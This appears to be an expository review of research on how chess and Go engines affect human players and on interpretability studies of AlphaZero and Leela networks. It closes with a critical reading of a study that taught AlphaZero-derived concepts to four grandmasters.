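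Ben-Moshe and Genesove's main candidate for the cause is Stockfish 12, released in September 2020, which added the neural network and gained about 130 rating points over its predecessor in games between engines. Stockfish was already superhuman, so it isn't obvious why a stronger version should help people. They explain that players had doubted its judgement in closed, slow positions, and that once players could trust the recommended move, they could spend their time understanding it.

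The paper notes that it has no data on engine use, and that the pandemic could have changed how people prepare or how much risk they take. It also has no record of the moves. Draws would become more common if players had learned to make fewer mistakes, but also if they had memorised safe openings or accepted more draw offers.

The new engine's effect may be smaller than it appears, for two reasons. First, among pairs who met in both periods, draws were already rising by about 0.4 percentage points a year before the pandemic. The midpoints of the two periods are five years apart, so that trend alone could explain up to half of the increase within these pairs, and would explain about a quarter of the increase in the full sample. Second, part of the apparent gain among weaker players may come from ratings drifting too low. The international chess federation was concerned about this drift and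 raised all ratings below 2000 in March 2024, by 120 points at 1700.

### Who asks an engine for feedback

Riedl and Bogert (2024), in *Who Benefits from AI?*, studied who uses engine analysis and whether it helps them. Their data come from Lichess, a free chess site where players can have Stockfish grade every move of a finished game and show what would have been better. Lichess shows whether someone has analysed a game, but not who it was, so the researchers chose games between people and bots, in which the person almost certainly asked for the analysis. The data contain 403,010 games by 52,251 people, with at most 50 games per person.

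Most players never requested an analysis. Those who did preferred to analyse games they had not lost. The chance that a player would request an analysis was 21% after such a game and 11% after a loss. Stronger players were more willing to study their losses, and the odds of doing so rose by about 23% for each standard deviation in rating, or about 300 points.

Comparing players who use feedback with players who don't can overstate its benefit. Motivated players probably use feedback more, but they also solve more puzzles and concentrate harder, so they would improve anyway. Riedl and Bogert avoid part of this problem by comparing each player only with the same player at other times. By this measure, past feedback had no overall effect on accuracy. Average accuracy was 88 points. Each analysed loss was associated with an increase of 0.05 points, and each analysed win with a decrease of 0.05.

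Ordinary swings in form would produce the same pattern, so this may not be a reason to study one's losses. If a player has a bad week, analyses some of the losses and then returns to normal, the data will show analysed losses followed by better play, even if the player learned nothing. After a good week, the data will show analysed wins followed by worse play. Swings in form matter less over longer periods, and the estimates do shrink. For losses, they fall from 0.11 points per analysed game in each player's first 30 games to 0.03 in the first 70. Diminishing returns to analysis could also explain the decline.

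Riedl and Bogert are more concerned that a player's motivation changes over time. They correct for this with a control function. They first predict whether a player will request an analysis, using circumstances that should affect access to the feature but not skill, such as whether the player has used it before and how many games other people analysed that day. The part of the decision that this prediction doesn't explain serves as a proxy for motivation, and they add it to the equation for accuracy. They do the same for losing a game, which may also depend on motivation. With these corrections, all the effects of feedback become zero.

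One weakness of the correction is that players choose when to start using the feature, and motivated players start sooner. The adjustment for losing is a bigger problem. Its coefficient is −5.17 accuracy points, almost exactly the difference in accuracy between lost games and others in the data, so the adjustment appears to hold the result of the current game fixed. If feedback helps people play better and therefore lose less, comparing only games with similar results leaves out some of the benefit.

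The study gives good reasons to distrust simple comparisons between people who use engines and people who don't. It is less convincing as evidence that analysis is useless, because the average player analysed 1.2 games, and players who reached 50 games took 53 days on average. A Go professional who spends hours a day with an engine for years uses it very differently.

### The gap between weaker and stronger players

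Riedl and Bogert conclude that engine feedback widens the skill gap. They divided the players at the median rating and estimated each half's gain in accuracy per analysed game, without correcting for motivation. The estimate was 0.021 points for the weaker half and 0.037 for the stronger half. This difference is statistically clear but very small. After 50 analysed games, about the most anyone in the data had, it would add up to 0.8 points, while the standard deviation of accuracy between games is 6.5 points. Stronger players also analyse their losses more often, which could increase the difference.

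Among Go professionals, the weaker players gained more, and in the tournament games Ben-Moshe and Genesove examined, the gains also look larger at lower ratings. Professionals and tournament players have strong reasons to study with an engine, whatever their level, while on a free website the players who are already good tend to put in more effort. An engine could therefore narrow the gap among people who all study hard and widen it where the stronger players study more.

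### Measuring variety in openings

To measure variety, Riedl and Bogert sorted games by the standard catalogue of chess openings and calculated 1 minus the Gini coefficient. The Gini coefficient, often used to measure income inequality, is 0 if every opening is equally common and approaches 1 if almost all games use the same one. For example, if players choose each of four openings 25 times in 100 games, the coefficient is 0 and variety is 1. If they choose one opening 70 times and the others 10 times each, the coefficient is 0.45 and variety falls to 0.55.

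The paper also describes its measure as the chance that two random games share an opening. That chance would go up when variety goes down, but the researchers consistently treat higher values as more variety, which is correct for 1 minus the ordinary Gini coefficient.

Groups of players who had received more feedback used a narrower range of openings, with a correlation of −0.59. Individual players also repeated themselves more, with the odds of reusing an opening from their last five games rising by about 3% with each doubling of past feedback. But players who analyse many games differ from others in many ways, and some may have decided to specialise.

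To test for cause and effect, the researchers used a regression discontinuity in time, which compares an outcome shortly before and after a sudden change. If nothing else happens at that moment, a jump in the outcome must come from the change. They studied 42 updates to Lichess between late 2020 and mid-2023, and counted the 24 whose release notes mentioned "analysis" as related to engine feedback. They compared these with the other 18 updates and 100 random dates. The table gives the change in variety after each kind of date, in standard deviations of daily variety.

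| | 15 days before and after | 30 days before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Updates related to analysis | −0.14 | −0.27 |
| Other updates | +0.19 | +0.17 |
| Random dates | −0.06 | −0.04 |

Variety fell after the updates related to analysis, with no clear effect after the random dates. But there is no direct evidence that these updates led more people to request an analysis, and a release note can mention "analysis" when describing a minor fix. The updates came about every 22 days on average, so the days after one were often also the days before the next. Variety rose after the other updates, which is also strange. Riedl and Bogert think that improved puzzles and lessons may have broadened people's skills, but few players would change their openings within two weeks for that reason.

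The paper describes its daily figures as covering the whole platform, yet it excludes days with fewer than 100 games. Lichess hosts more than 90 million games a month, so the figures probably cover only the games against bots. People use bots to practise particular openings, so their choices may differ from those they make against other people. Overall, the evidence suggests that feedback makes players' openings more alike, but it is weaker than the evidence from the sudden change in corner patterns among Go professionals.

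Many chess players believe that engines have made people play more alike. Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues surveyed 50 people for *Mixture of Masters* (2026), mostly connected with a university tournament in Bologna in September 2025, and 60% agreed that heavy reliance on AI has flattened differences in style. The respondents were mostly good university players rather than grandmasters, and with so few of them, chance alone could shift that figure by about 14 percentage points either way. The question also followed a paragraph describing concerns about players becoming more alike, which may have encouraged people to agree.

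The same people had trouble identifying styles. 92% of them said that playing styles exist, but when Frisoni and colleagues asked them to assign a style to each of ten leading grandmasters, they largely agreed on only four of the players. Players may therefore conclude that everyone has the same style because everyone uses the same openings, though people can open the same way and play the later game quite differently.

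### Lost variety or discarded mistakes

A fall in variety is harmless if it comes from players abandoning openings that lose by force. Riedl and Bogert acknowledge that this may explain part of the decline they found, but reply that variety fell mainly among players who had received feedback. Those players are the ones who would have learned which openings are bad, so we would expect the same pattern even if they had dropped only bad openings.

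Their finding that feedback did not improve accuracy counts slightly against the idea that players discarded mistakes, because better openings should raise accuracy a little. But the opening is only a small part of a game, so the effect would be hard to detect.

One could start by having an engine grade the openings that players abandoned. Losing an opening matters little if it gives the opponent a large advantage. If the engine rates an abandoned opening about as highly as its replacement, players may have followed a fashion. One could also check how the opening scored between equally rated players before it disappeared, and compare players who later dropped it with those who kept it.

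Comparing players who use different engines could also help to separate learning from imitation. Two strong engines often rank different moves first when several are good. If each group of players converges on its own engine's first choices where the engines differ, the players are copying those choices. If both groups drop the same openings, those openings were probably bad.

Losing variety could also make players worse at handling new positions, because they would see fewer kinds of them. Grades for opening play would not measure this harm. Researchers could test for it with Chess960, which shuffles the pieces' starting squares and makes memorised openings useless. If players with narrow repertoires do worse at Chess960 than others with the same rating in ordinary chess, variety has some value as training.

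Among weaker players, I expect much of the change to be an improvement, since many of their openings are bad. Strong players had mostly given up bad openings before neural-network engines arrived, so when their choices converge, they are more likely to be choosing among moves of similar quality. They also have a reason to bring some variety back, because a sound but neglected opening becomes more useful when every opponent has prepared for the same few lines. All the respondents in Frisoni and colleagues' survey agreed that surprise still matters in games between people.

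## Finding chess concepts inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero outputs moves without explanations, so researchers at DeepMind have looked for the reasons inside its neural network. Each layer of the network turns a position into a long list of numbers, called activations. If AlphaZero's play depends on ideas that human players lack, these numbers should contain some trace of them.

### Probing for concepts that already have names

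McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, began with familiar ideas such as king safety. They used linear probes, which are weighted sums of a layer's activations that predict some property of the position. To build a probe for king safety, they took 100,000 positions from an archive of human games, computed Stockfish 8's king-safety score for each, and recorded the activations at one layer. They then looked for the weights w that bring

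w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + w₃z₃ + … + b

as close as possible to Stockfish's score, where z₁, z₂ and so on are the activations. A penalty on the weights pushes most of them to zero. If the sum also predicts the score in 30,000 fresh positions, the layer holds information about king safety in an easily readable form.

The researchers fitted a separate probe for each concept at every layer and at many points in a million-step training run. For many concepts, the probes predicted poorly until about step 32,000 and then improved quickly. Accuracy typically rose through the first ten of the network's 20 blocks of layers and then levelled off. Probes on the raw board or on an untrained network did much worse, so the network must have acquired the information during training, which included no human games.

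Information can be present in a network without affecting its output, so McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict AlphaZero's estimate of the result from six of Stockfish's scores. Material and space began to contribute after 2,000 training steps. King safety, threats and mobility followed after 8,000 but contributed little until about 32,000. These are still correlations, but Vladimir Kramnik, world champion from 2000 to 2007 and a co-author of the paper, described a similar order. Before seeing the other results, he studied games between versions from different stages of training. He found that the version from step 16,000 valued the pieces only crudely, and that the version from step 64,000 was better than the one from step 32,000 mainly at king safety.

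A probe can find only concepts that researchers already know how to compute. McGrath and colleagues tested for Stockfish's evaluation terms and wrote formulas for 116 other concepts. Probe accuracy levelled off halfway through the network, which suggests that the later blocks either select moves or compute something missing from the list. Stockfish's score for threats became harder to predict again late in training, as AlphaZero became stronger. The researchers also used an algorithm to split the activations into recurring patterns without any labels, and they could not explain most of the patterns in the later layers.

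### Knowledge that only the machine has

A second team, which shared several members with the first, searched for the unnamed concepts. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) write M for the machine's knowledge and H for human knowledge. The overlap, M∩H, includes the value of a queen, and H−M is knowledge that only humans have. The researchers wanted to find M−H, the knowledge that only the machine has. They exclude any advantage that comes from calculation alone but include new ways of reasoning with familiar ideas.

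It is hard to say where H, human knowledge, ends, because almost any plan in chess combines ideas that already have names. The paper's main example of M−H, knowledge that machines have and humans don't, is AlphaGo's move 37. Today's engines rate some alternatives about as highly, so the move is clearer evidence that AlphaGo played differently from people than that it had something to teach them.

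Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge that is useful for some task and contains nothing irrelevant. They represent it as a concept vector v, a list with one number for each activation in a layer. Multiplying each of a position's activations z by the matching number in v and adding the products gives v·z, the strength of the concept in that position. A probe uses the same arithmetic, but here no person has to label the positions.

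### From a search tree to a vector

AlphaZero's own search takes the place of the labels. Schut and colleagues assume that the line the search prefers contains more of some concept than the lines it rejects, and they find a vector for it as follows:

1. They run the tree search from a position and take the line that AlphaZero prefers.
2. They take an inferior line from the same tree, one with a lower estimated value or fewer playouts. If the two lines are about equal on both counts, they drop the pair, because the choice between them may be arbitrary.
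3. They feed the positions from both lines into the network and record the activations at one layer. At step t, these are z⁺ₜ for the preferred line and z⁻ₜ for the inferior one.
4. They look for the vector with the smallest L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its entries, that scores the preferred line at least as high at every step:

minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + |v₃| + … subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every t

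They add further inequalities from inferior lines that branch off one or more moves later. For plans that work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, they reverse the inequality. If a concept matters only to the side carrying out the plan, they compare only every second position.

A network with just two activations per layer makes the calculation easy to follow. Suppose two lines produce these invented numbers:

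| | Preferred line | Inferior line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | (3, 2) | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Step 2 | (4, 1) | (2, 2) | (2, −1) |

As printed, the formula has a useless solution. The vector (0, 0) gives every position a score of 0, which satisfies all the inequalities with the smallest possible norm. To rule it out, let the preferred line score at least 1 point higher at each step:

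2v₁ + v₂ ≥ 1 and 2v₁ − v₂ ≥ 1

Adding the two inequalities gives 4v₁ ≥ 2, so v₁ must be at least 0.5. The solution with the smallest L1 norm is v = (0.5, 0), whose norm is 0.5. The vector (0.6, 0.2) also satisfies both inequalities, but its norm is 0.8. The first activation was higher along the preferred line at both steps, while the second was higher once and lower once, so v gives weight only to the first. Minimising the L1 norm tends to produce such zeros, and the researchers use it to keep irrelevant information out of a concept.

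In the real network, such a vector is easy to find even if the plan rests on no general idea. The two layers that Schut and colleagues searched have 16,384 activations each. If the preferred line is ten steps long and inferior lines branch off at five points, there are at most 50 inequalities. With so many more activations than inequalities, some vector will nearly always satisfy them all. The researchers acknowledge that many candidates may apply to only one position or describe something players already know. Most of the evidence that a vector is a concept must therefore come from the later filtering.

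### Checks on known concepts

The method can also use labelled positions, so it can be tested on known concepts. The inequalities then come from positions that contain the concept instead of from two lines of play. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, the study's 2023 preprint, covers four kinds of known concept: pieces on the board, Stockfish's evaluation terms, openings, and themes from the Strategic Test Suite, a collection of chess problems sorted by strategic idea.

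The preprint also includes an amplification test, which artificially strengthens a concept by adding a multiple of its vector to the activations while the network processes a position, then checks how the output changes. A probe can detect information that the network does not use, but if the output changes as the concept predicts, the vector has some influence on play. *unsupervised methods for concept discovery in alphazero*, a post on LessWrong, refers to similar research on language models, in which adding or subtracting such vectors changed what the models wrote.

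Schut and colleagues conclude from the tests with labels that their method finds high-quality vectors from little data. This is reassuring about the optimisation, but less so about the unknown concepts. Positions that people chose for a shared theme have a concept in common that a vector can represent, but inequalities that all come from a single search tree may not.

### Positions where two versions disagree

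To avoid rediscovering the basics, Schut and colleagues compared two versions of AlphaZero that were 75 Elo points apart. With that gap, the stronger version should score about 61% against the weaker. The researchers went through AlphaZero's games and kept the positions (3,974 in the preprint) where the two policy networks ranked different moves first. Whatever led the networks to prefer different moves must have developed late in training.

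A late change of preference need not reflect new knowledge. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times and looked at Black's third move in the Ruy Lopez, a classical opening in which many players consider a knight move and a rook's pawn move equally good. Two networks gave the knight move a probability of about 90%, and the other two gave the pawn move almost as much. Evidently, a network can settle on one of two equal moves by chance. Dropping pairs of lines that are about equal removes some of these cases, but a strong preference also directs most of the playouts to the favoured move, which can make the lines look unequal even when the moves are equally good.

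### Teaching a student network

Next, Schut and colleagues tested whether each concept could help another network. They first collected prototypes, positions that show the concept clearly. A position qualifies if its own preferred and inferior lines satisfy the inequalities for v at every step. In the toy example, with v = (0.5, 0), a preferred line with activations (5, 3) scores 2.5 and an inferior one with (4, 5) scores 2, so the position passes. If the preferred line had (2, 6) and the inferior one (3, 1), the scores would be 1 and 1.5, and the position would fail.

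The resulting plans can look odd. In one of these prototypes, White's queen and rooks are ready to attack a weakened black king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats the queen to c1 and begins to move its pieces to the other side of the board. It calculates that only this slow plan keeps White's advantage.

The researchers split the prototypes at random into a training set and a test set. As the student they used an earlier checkpoint of AlphaZero, the latest one that agreed with the final version, the teacher, on the best move in fewer than 20% of the test positions. They then adjusted the student to minimise

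KL(teacher, student) = Σ p_teacher × log(p_teacher / p_student)

over the training prototypes, where the sum runs over the possible moves and p is the probability that each network gives to a move. The result is zero when the two networks give every move the same probability. Finally, they measured how often teacher and student chose the same move in the test prototypes. Other students received random positions from AlphaZero's games instead.

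Students that trained on prototypes learned much faster. After 50 passes through a small set, they matched the teacher on new prototypes about as often as a version of AlphaZero trained for 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play. They couldn't have done this by memorising positions, since they hadn't seen the test prototypes before, so it counts as transfer in the sense used for human players.

But the same students also improved more on random positions than students trained on random positions did. The prototypes may therefore be good training material regardless of what the vector represents, perhaps because they contain clearer plans. Schut and colleagues could check this by training a student on one concept and testing it on another. If the student improved as much on the second concept as on the first, the two vectors would not represent separate units of knowledge.

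A student can also learn to agree with AlphaZero without playing better. The test treats AlphaZero's move as the correct answer, so a student that picked up one of AlphaZero's mistakes would get credit for it. Having a stronger engine grade the student's moves before and after training would show whether its play improved.

This stage removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts. Schut and colleagues link the figure to the rule for choosing a student, but they don't say how many concepts were removed because a student tried and failed to learn them.

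### Whether a network can stand in for a grandmaster

The published learning curves are for a student network that had completed 16,000 training steps. If its training went like the run that Kramnik examined, it had only a crude estimate of what the pieces are worth at that stage. Almost any set of well-played positions should help such a student, and a concept that it can learn may already be familiar to a world champion.

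The student also learns differently from a person. Training adjusts millions of numbers slightly on each of 50 passes, whereas a person sees a handful of puzzles and looks for a common idea. The network might pick up a statistical pattern too diffuse for a person to notice, or fail to learn from the whole set what a person could learn from one good example or a sentence of explanation. The preprint warns that teaching an AI student may differ from teaching people.

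The test with students is best understood as an easy way to discard vectors that carry no usable information. It can't predict which remaining concepts people can learn. The researchers needed human volunteers to test that, and four grandmasters solved more puzzles after studying AlphaZero's solutions, though the numbers were small.

### Measuring novelty

Useful concepts may still be familiar ones, so Schut and colleagues also filtered for novelty. They ran positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's games through AlphaZero's network. For each set, they extracted the main directions in which the activations vary, using a standard technique called singular value decomposition. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector from k of the human directions and, separately, from k of AlphaZero's:

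novelty = squared error with human directions − squared error with AlphaZero's directions

For the toy vector (0.5, 0) and k = 1, a main direction of (0.6, 0.8) in the human games leaves a squared error of 0.16 in the best reconstruction. A main direction of (0.8, 0.6) in AlphaZero's games leaves an error of 0.09. The novelty score is the difference, 0.07, so the direction from AlphaZero's games reconstructs this concept slightly better. The researchers kept a concept only if its score was positive for every value of k they tried.

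This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the test with students. Of every 10,000 candidates, about 240 would pass the first stage and 175 would pass both.

The novelty filter is lenient. The concept vectors come from positions in AlphaZero's games, so directions from those same games should describe them better than directions from human games, even for an old concept. The filter also has no minimum score, so a tiny but consistent advantage is enough. Researchers could test how lenient it is by deriving vectors for familiar concepts, such as king safety or the bishop pair, from AlphaZero's games and running them through the filter. If these vectors often pass, passing is weak evidence that a concept is new.

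Even a perfect comparison of games would not show what players know, because people know many things they don't play. Go teachers knew the early 3-3 invasion well enough to forbid it, yet it would hardly appear in an archive of professional games from before AlphaGo. In chess, strong opponents see many good ideas coming and prevent them, so the ideas appear only in players' analysis. An idea missing from grandmasters' games could be unknown, rejected or just rare.

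Schut and colleagues measured novelty numerically rather than asking experts, because any verbal description of a new concept will use old words, such as sacrifice or weakness, that make it sound familiar. That is a fair reason to want an objective measure, but theirs captures how unusual AlphaZero's positions are to AlphaZero's own network, which could be quite different from what a person finds novel.

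### What the rank comparison proves

Schut and colleagues compared the ranks of sets of activations to support the claim that M−H exists and to decide which layers to search. The rank is the number of independent directions in which the activations vary, and the researchers treat it as a rough proxy for the number of concepts. They used 17,184 positions, more than the number of activations in any layer, so that the sample size would not limit the rank.

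| | Grandmasters' games | AlphaZero's games | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input (the board) | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| Layer 19 | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| Layer 20 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Layer 21 | 86 | 88 | 256 |
| Layer 23 | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

In layer 19, the last layer before the network splits into its policy and value outputs, AlphaZero's games span 412 more directions than the grandmasters' games, a difference of about 5%. In layer 23, which belongs to the policy, the difference is 3.5%. If the counts are exact, at least 412 independent directions in layer 19 occur in AlphaZero's games but not in the grandmasters' games.

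These directions might only reflect more varied positions. Schut and colleagues respond that more varied positions should also have a higher rank at the input, but AlphaZero's games have a slightly lower rank there. But positions can be more varied without having a higher rank at the input. Suppose the input records only whether a rook stands on one square and whether a bishop stands on another. In one set of games, each position has exactly one of these pieces in place. The other set also includes positions with both. Both sets have rank 2 at the input. If the network has an activation that responds only when both pieces are present, the second set has rank 3 inside the network, even though it adds only a new combination of pieces and no new idea.

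AlphaZero's games may well contain more such combinations than human games do. McGrath and colleagues found that the trained network's first-move preferences were about as varied as a choice among seven equally likely moves, compared with fewer than four for top-level human play at the end of the twentieth century. Different openings lead to different arrangements of pieces, and because the network learned from AlphaZero's games, its later layers are likely to be good at telling those arrangements apart.

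As a simple control, researchers could run games between very weak programs, which reach all sorts of strange positions, through the same network. If those games also had a higher rank than the grandmasters' games, a high rank could not be a sign of knowledge. Without this control, the comparison makes it credible that AlphaZero's games differ from human ones in ways that the network registers, and it gives a reasonable basis for choosing which layers to search, but it is weak evidence that any particular difference is worth learning.

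### Putting a concept into words

A vector that passes every filter is still a list of numbers, so people have to interpret what concept it represents. Schut and colleagues describe the concept behind the queen's retreat to c1 roughly as manoeuvres that span the whole board, but warn that any such label oversimplifies.

For another concept, Schut and colleagues drew a graph linking it to named concepts, based on how strongly and how often they occur together. It had positive links to recapturing and to White's space, meaning the territory that White's pieces and pawns control. The researchers suggest that the plan gains space and wins material back later. But many chess plans do this, and a player can't tell from the links when this plan is better than another. The researchers concede that it may not be clear what the examples of the concept have in common.

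These descriptions therefore fall short of an explanation. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes a test of whether a person has grasped a concept that has no name. The machine gives the person examples of the concept and quizzes on it, and the person then predicts the concept's value on a new board. This would be easy to grade with a concept vector. A player could say which of two lines has more of the concept, and the answer could be checked against v·z. Players who did well would have learned to recognise the concept, even if they couldn't name it or find AlphaZero's move.

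### Whether a concept is a direction

The method assumes that concepts are linear, meaning a weighted sum of activations can measure them. Schut and colleagues call this a strong assumption but point to its success in many other networks. McGrath's probes partly support it for familiar chess concepts but can't do so for unfamiliar ones, because a linear probe fails in the same way whether a concept is absent or present in a nonlinear form.

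DeepMind has not released AlphaZero's code or games from this work, so other researchers have mostly turned to the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero. Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, extended the comparison of preferred and inferior lines to Leela. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents the first network's activations as combinations of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Poupart splits this dictionary into two parts, one of which is meant to capture what the two lines have in common and the other how they differ.

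The separation mostly failed. A linear probe that used all the features to tell preferred lines from inferior ones reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.58. Guessing would score about 0.5 if both kinds of line were equally common. The probe scored 0.57 with only the features that should separate the lines, and 0.54 with only the shared ones, which should not have helped. Poupart interpreted some hand-picked features as threats by a rook or the protection of the king, ideas that every club player knows.

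This doesn't refute Schut and colleagues, because they fitted a new vector to each position, while Poupart looked for features that work across many positions. If different plans depend on different concepts, there may be no general sign of a good plan. But a search for shared features would also find almost nothing if Schut's vectors had only fitted the peculiarities of single positions. The main evidence against that explanation is that the student networks improved on positions they had not seen.

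Part of what the network has learned may be a procedure rather than a direction in its activations. McGrath and colleagues looked at the 12 positions where a probe's estimate of White's advantage most exceeded Stockfish's score. In all 12, White could capture Black's queen as part of an exchange. They suspect that AlphaZero's network had already taken the capture into account, while Stockfish leaves such exchanges to its search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) pursued this idea and presents evidence that Leela's policy network looks ahead internally, without tree search. That network treats each of the 64 squares as a separate item, which lets researchers see where on the board information is located.

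*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) studies the same behaviour with activation patching, replacing some activations with those from an altered position to see how the output changes. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) adds that learned preferences for certain moves can override the look-ahead. A concept vector might represent the result of such a calculation, but it would not show a player how to carry it out. Schut and colleagues' distinction between knowledge and calculation is therefore less clear inside the network, where some apparent knowledge may be calculation.

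### Tracing a whole network

Familiar concepts also seem to fade in the deeper layers of other chess networks. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) tested a grandmaster-level network with 270 million parameters. They could detect concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers, but only 50 to 65% in the deeper ones, whose representations they describe as alien. A simpler possibility, which McGrath and colleagues raise for AlphaZero, is that the later layers are mainly used to select a move. By then the network may no longer need a separate record of who controls the centre.

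*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough attempt to see what happens in between. The researchers broke down the computation in every layer of a Leela network into features, including the parts that pass information between squares. Three chess players rated from 1 to 5 how consistently each feature responded to the same kind of thing. The two types of feature averaged 4.15 and 3.73, compared with 2.05 for the network's individual neurons.

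For some features, the researchers also wrote a rule and checked it by computer. For a feature that responds to enemy pieces a pawn can capture, the rule held in 97% of the cases where the feature was active, and the feature was active in 87% of the cases that fit the rule. For a feature connected with checks that win the rook or queen behind the king, the figures were 72% and 12%. That rule is much broader than whatever the feature responds to, which nobody has yet fully described. This method has the same limit as McGrath's probes, because someone has to be able to state the rule first.

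Lin and colleagues can also trace how features combine to produce a move by switching a feature off and measuring how the probability of the move and the strength of later features change. In one position, White could checkmate immediately with the queen, but the network, playing without search, gave the mating move a probability of only 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. The researchers traced the mating move's low probability to features that gave too much weight to the defensive role of a white pawn on g2.

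Some of what is unique to the machine is therefore error. The network could yield a vector for that excessive caution just as it could for a brilliant plan, and human games might well lack both. Schut and colleagues choose their preferred lines using AlphaZero's search, which corrects many of the network's mistakes, so such vectors are less likely in their work. To rule them out, they would need to check with an independent engine that the moves based on a concept are better than the ones people would play.

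## Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to four grandmasters

Student networks had learned from AlphaZero's concept positions, but the student in the published results was early in its training. Schut and colleagues then gave the same kind of positions to four of the world's best chess players. The players solved more puzzles after studying AlphaZero's solutions than before. But the numbers are small, and learning the concepts is only one of several possible explanations.

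### Solving, studying, solving again

*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess, names the participants as Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion; Hou Yifan, a former women's world champion; Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, a former world champion in blitz, a very fast form of chess; and Dommaraju Gukesh, who won the world title in December 2024, after the study. All four rank in the top 0.004% of internationally rated players. Kramnik had already worked with DeepMind on the search for familiar concepts in AlphaZero, so he knew the engine's style well.

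The study had three phases:

1. Each grandmaster tried to find the best move in a set of puzzles, four for each concept.
2. The grandmaster saw the same puzzles again, now with the lines that AlphaZero had calculated.
3. The grandmaster solved new puzzles, again four per concept.

Three of the players studied three concepts each and the fourth studied four. No concept was given to more than one player, so the study covered 13. The researchers randomly assigned each concept's puzzles to the set before the teaching or the set after it. According to *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, the 2023 preprint, the players worked at home and had two hours to solve the first set, one hour to study the solutions and two hours to solve the new set. Each set had 12 puzzles, so players had an average of ten minutes to solve each puzzle and five to study each solution.

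The researchers taught each concept through puzzles, without naming or describing it, because any explanation that people wrote for AlphaZero's moves might be wrong. This resembles ordinary chess training, in which a coach hands out puzzles on one theme. The players wrote down their thoughts on each position, and a correct move with the wrong reasoning counted as a mistake.

### What 52 puzzles can show

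All four players solved more puzzles in the last phase than in the first:

| Grandmaster | Before | After | Additional puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 5 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 3 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 2 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) | 1 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 52 (46%) | 11 |

The counts follow from the percentages in the preprint. The journal version contains a minor inconsistency. It gives the fourth player's second score as 7 of 15 but reports a gain of 6 percentage points, which fits 7 of 16.

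The success rate rose by 21 percentage points. If every puzzle is a separate trial, the standard error of that difference is

√(0.25 × 0.75/52 + 0.46 × 0.54/52) ≈ 0.092

or about 9 points. The 95% range extends roughly two standard errors either way, so the true gain could be anywhere from 3 to 39 points. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because puzzles on the same concept are related and a player can have a good or a bad day.

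Nearly half of the additional solutions came from the first grandmaster. Without that player, the number solved rises from 13 of 40 to 19 of 40, and the confidence interval for the change runs from a loss of 6 percentage points to a gain of 36. All four players improved, but that would happen one time in 16 even if the teaching had no effect and each player were equally likely to do better or worse.

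Schut and colleagues also compared the scores by concept. On average, the players solved 0.85 more puzzles per concept. They did better on eight concepts, the same on three and worse on two. The paper gives a standard error of 0.12 for the average, which can't be right. With eight concepts going up, two going down and a total gain of 11 puzzles, the standard error must be at least 0.32, however the gains were distributed. Even at 0.32, the average gain per concept could be as small as 0.15 puzzles or as large as 1.5. This is still some evidence of improvement, but it is much weaker than the paper's standard error implies and about as strong as the comparison of all the puzzles.

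Schut and colleagues call the work a "preliminary human study" and a proof of concept, and say that firm statistical conclusions would need a larger study.

### A bishop move that provokes a pawn

The paper discusses one concept in detail and illustrates it with two puzzles. The grandmaster who was taught this concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

One of these puzzles comes from the opening, with White to make the ninth move. The grandmaster chose 9.Be3, moving the bishop to e3, a natural move that brings a piece into play and helps control the center. AlphaZero instead plays 9.Bg5, putting the bishop two squares further up the board. Black can chase it away by advancing a pawn from h7 to h6, and the bishop then retreats to e3, the square the grandmaster had chosen.

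AlphaZero's line reaches the same position as the grandmaster's move, with Black to play in both cases, except that Black has had a free pawn move. The line provokes that move because the pawn helps shelter Black's king and is worse placed on h6.

The difference matters if Black castles behind those pawns and the players then exchange pieces in the center. A black knight moves to g4, uncovering an attack on White's queen. White takes the knight anyway, Black takes the queen, and White takes the bishop that captured it. White has given up a queen, worth 9 points by the usual count, for a knight, a bishop and a pawn, worth 7 together. White still stands better if Black's pawn is on h6, because the king is vulnerable, but would be losing if the pawn were still on h7.

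The Lichess post gives another reason for provoking the pawn move to h6. After the grandmaster's choice, Black can reach a good position by exchanging knights and then advancing another pawn to f5. That advance is weaker with a pawn on h6.

This explanation identifies the feature that matters, and anyone can test it by putting the pawn back on h7 and watching the engine's evaluation change. But it covers only 9.Bg5 in this position, not what the move has in common with the other puzzles.

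### A quiet queen move and a pawn sacrifice

The other puzzle begins much later in a game. AlphaZero plays 21.Qd2, a short queen move that captures nothing and makes no obvious threat. The grandmaster missed it but clearly explained its purpose after seeing AlphaZero's lines. The queen keeps a black knight out of e4, guards f4, and will be well placed if White later advances a pawn to b4.

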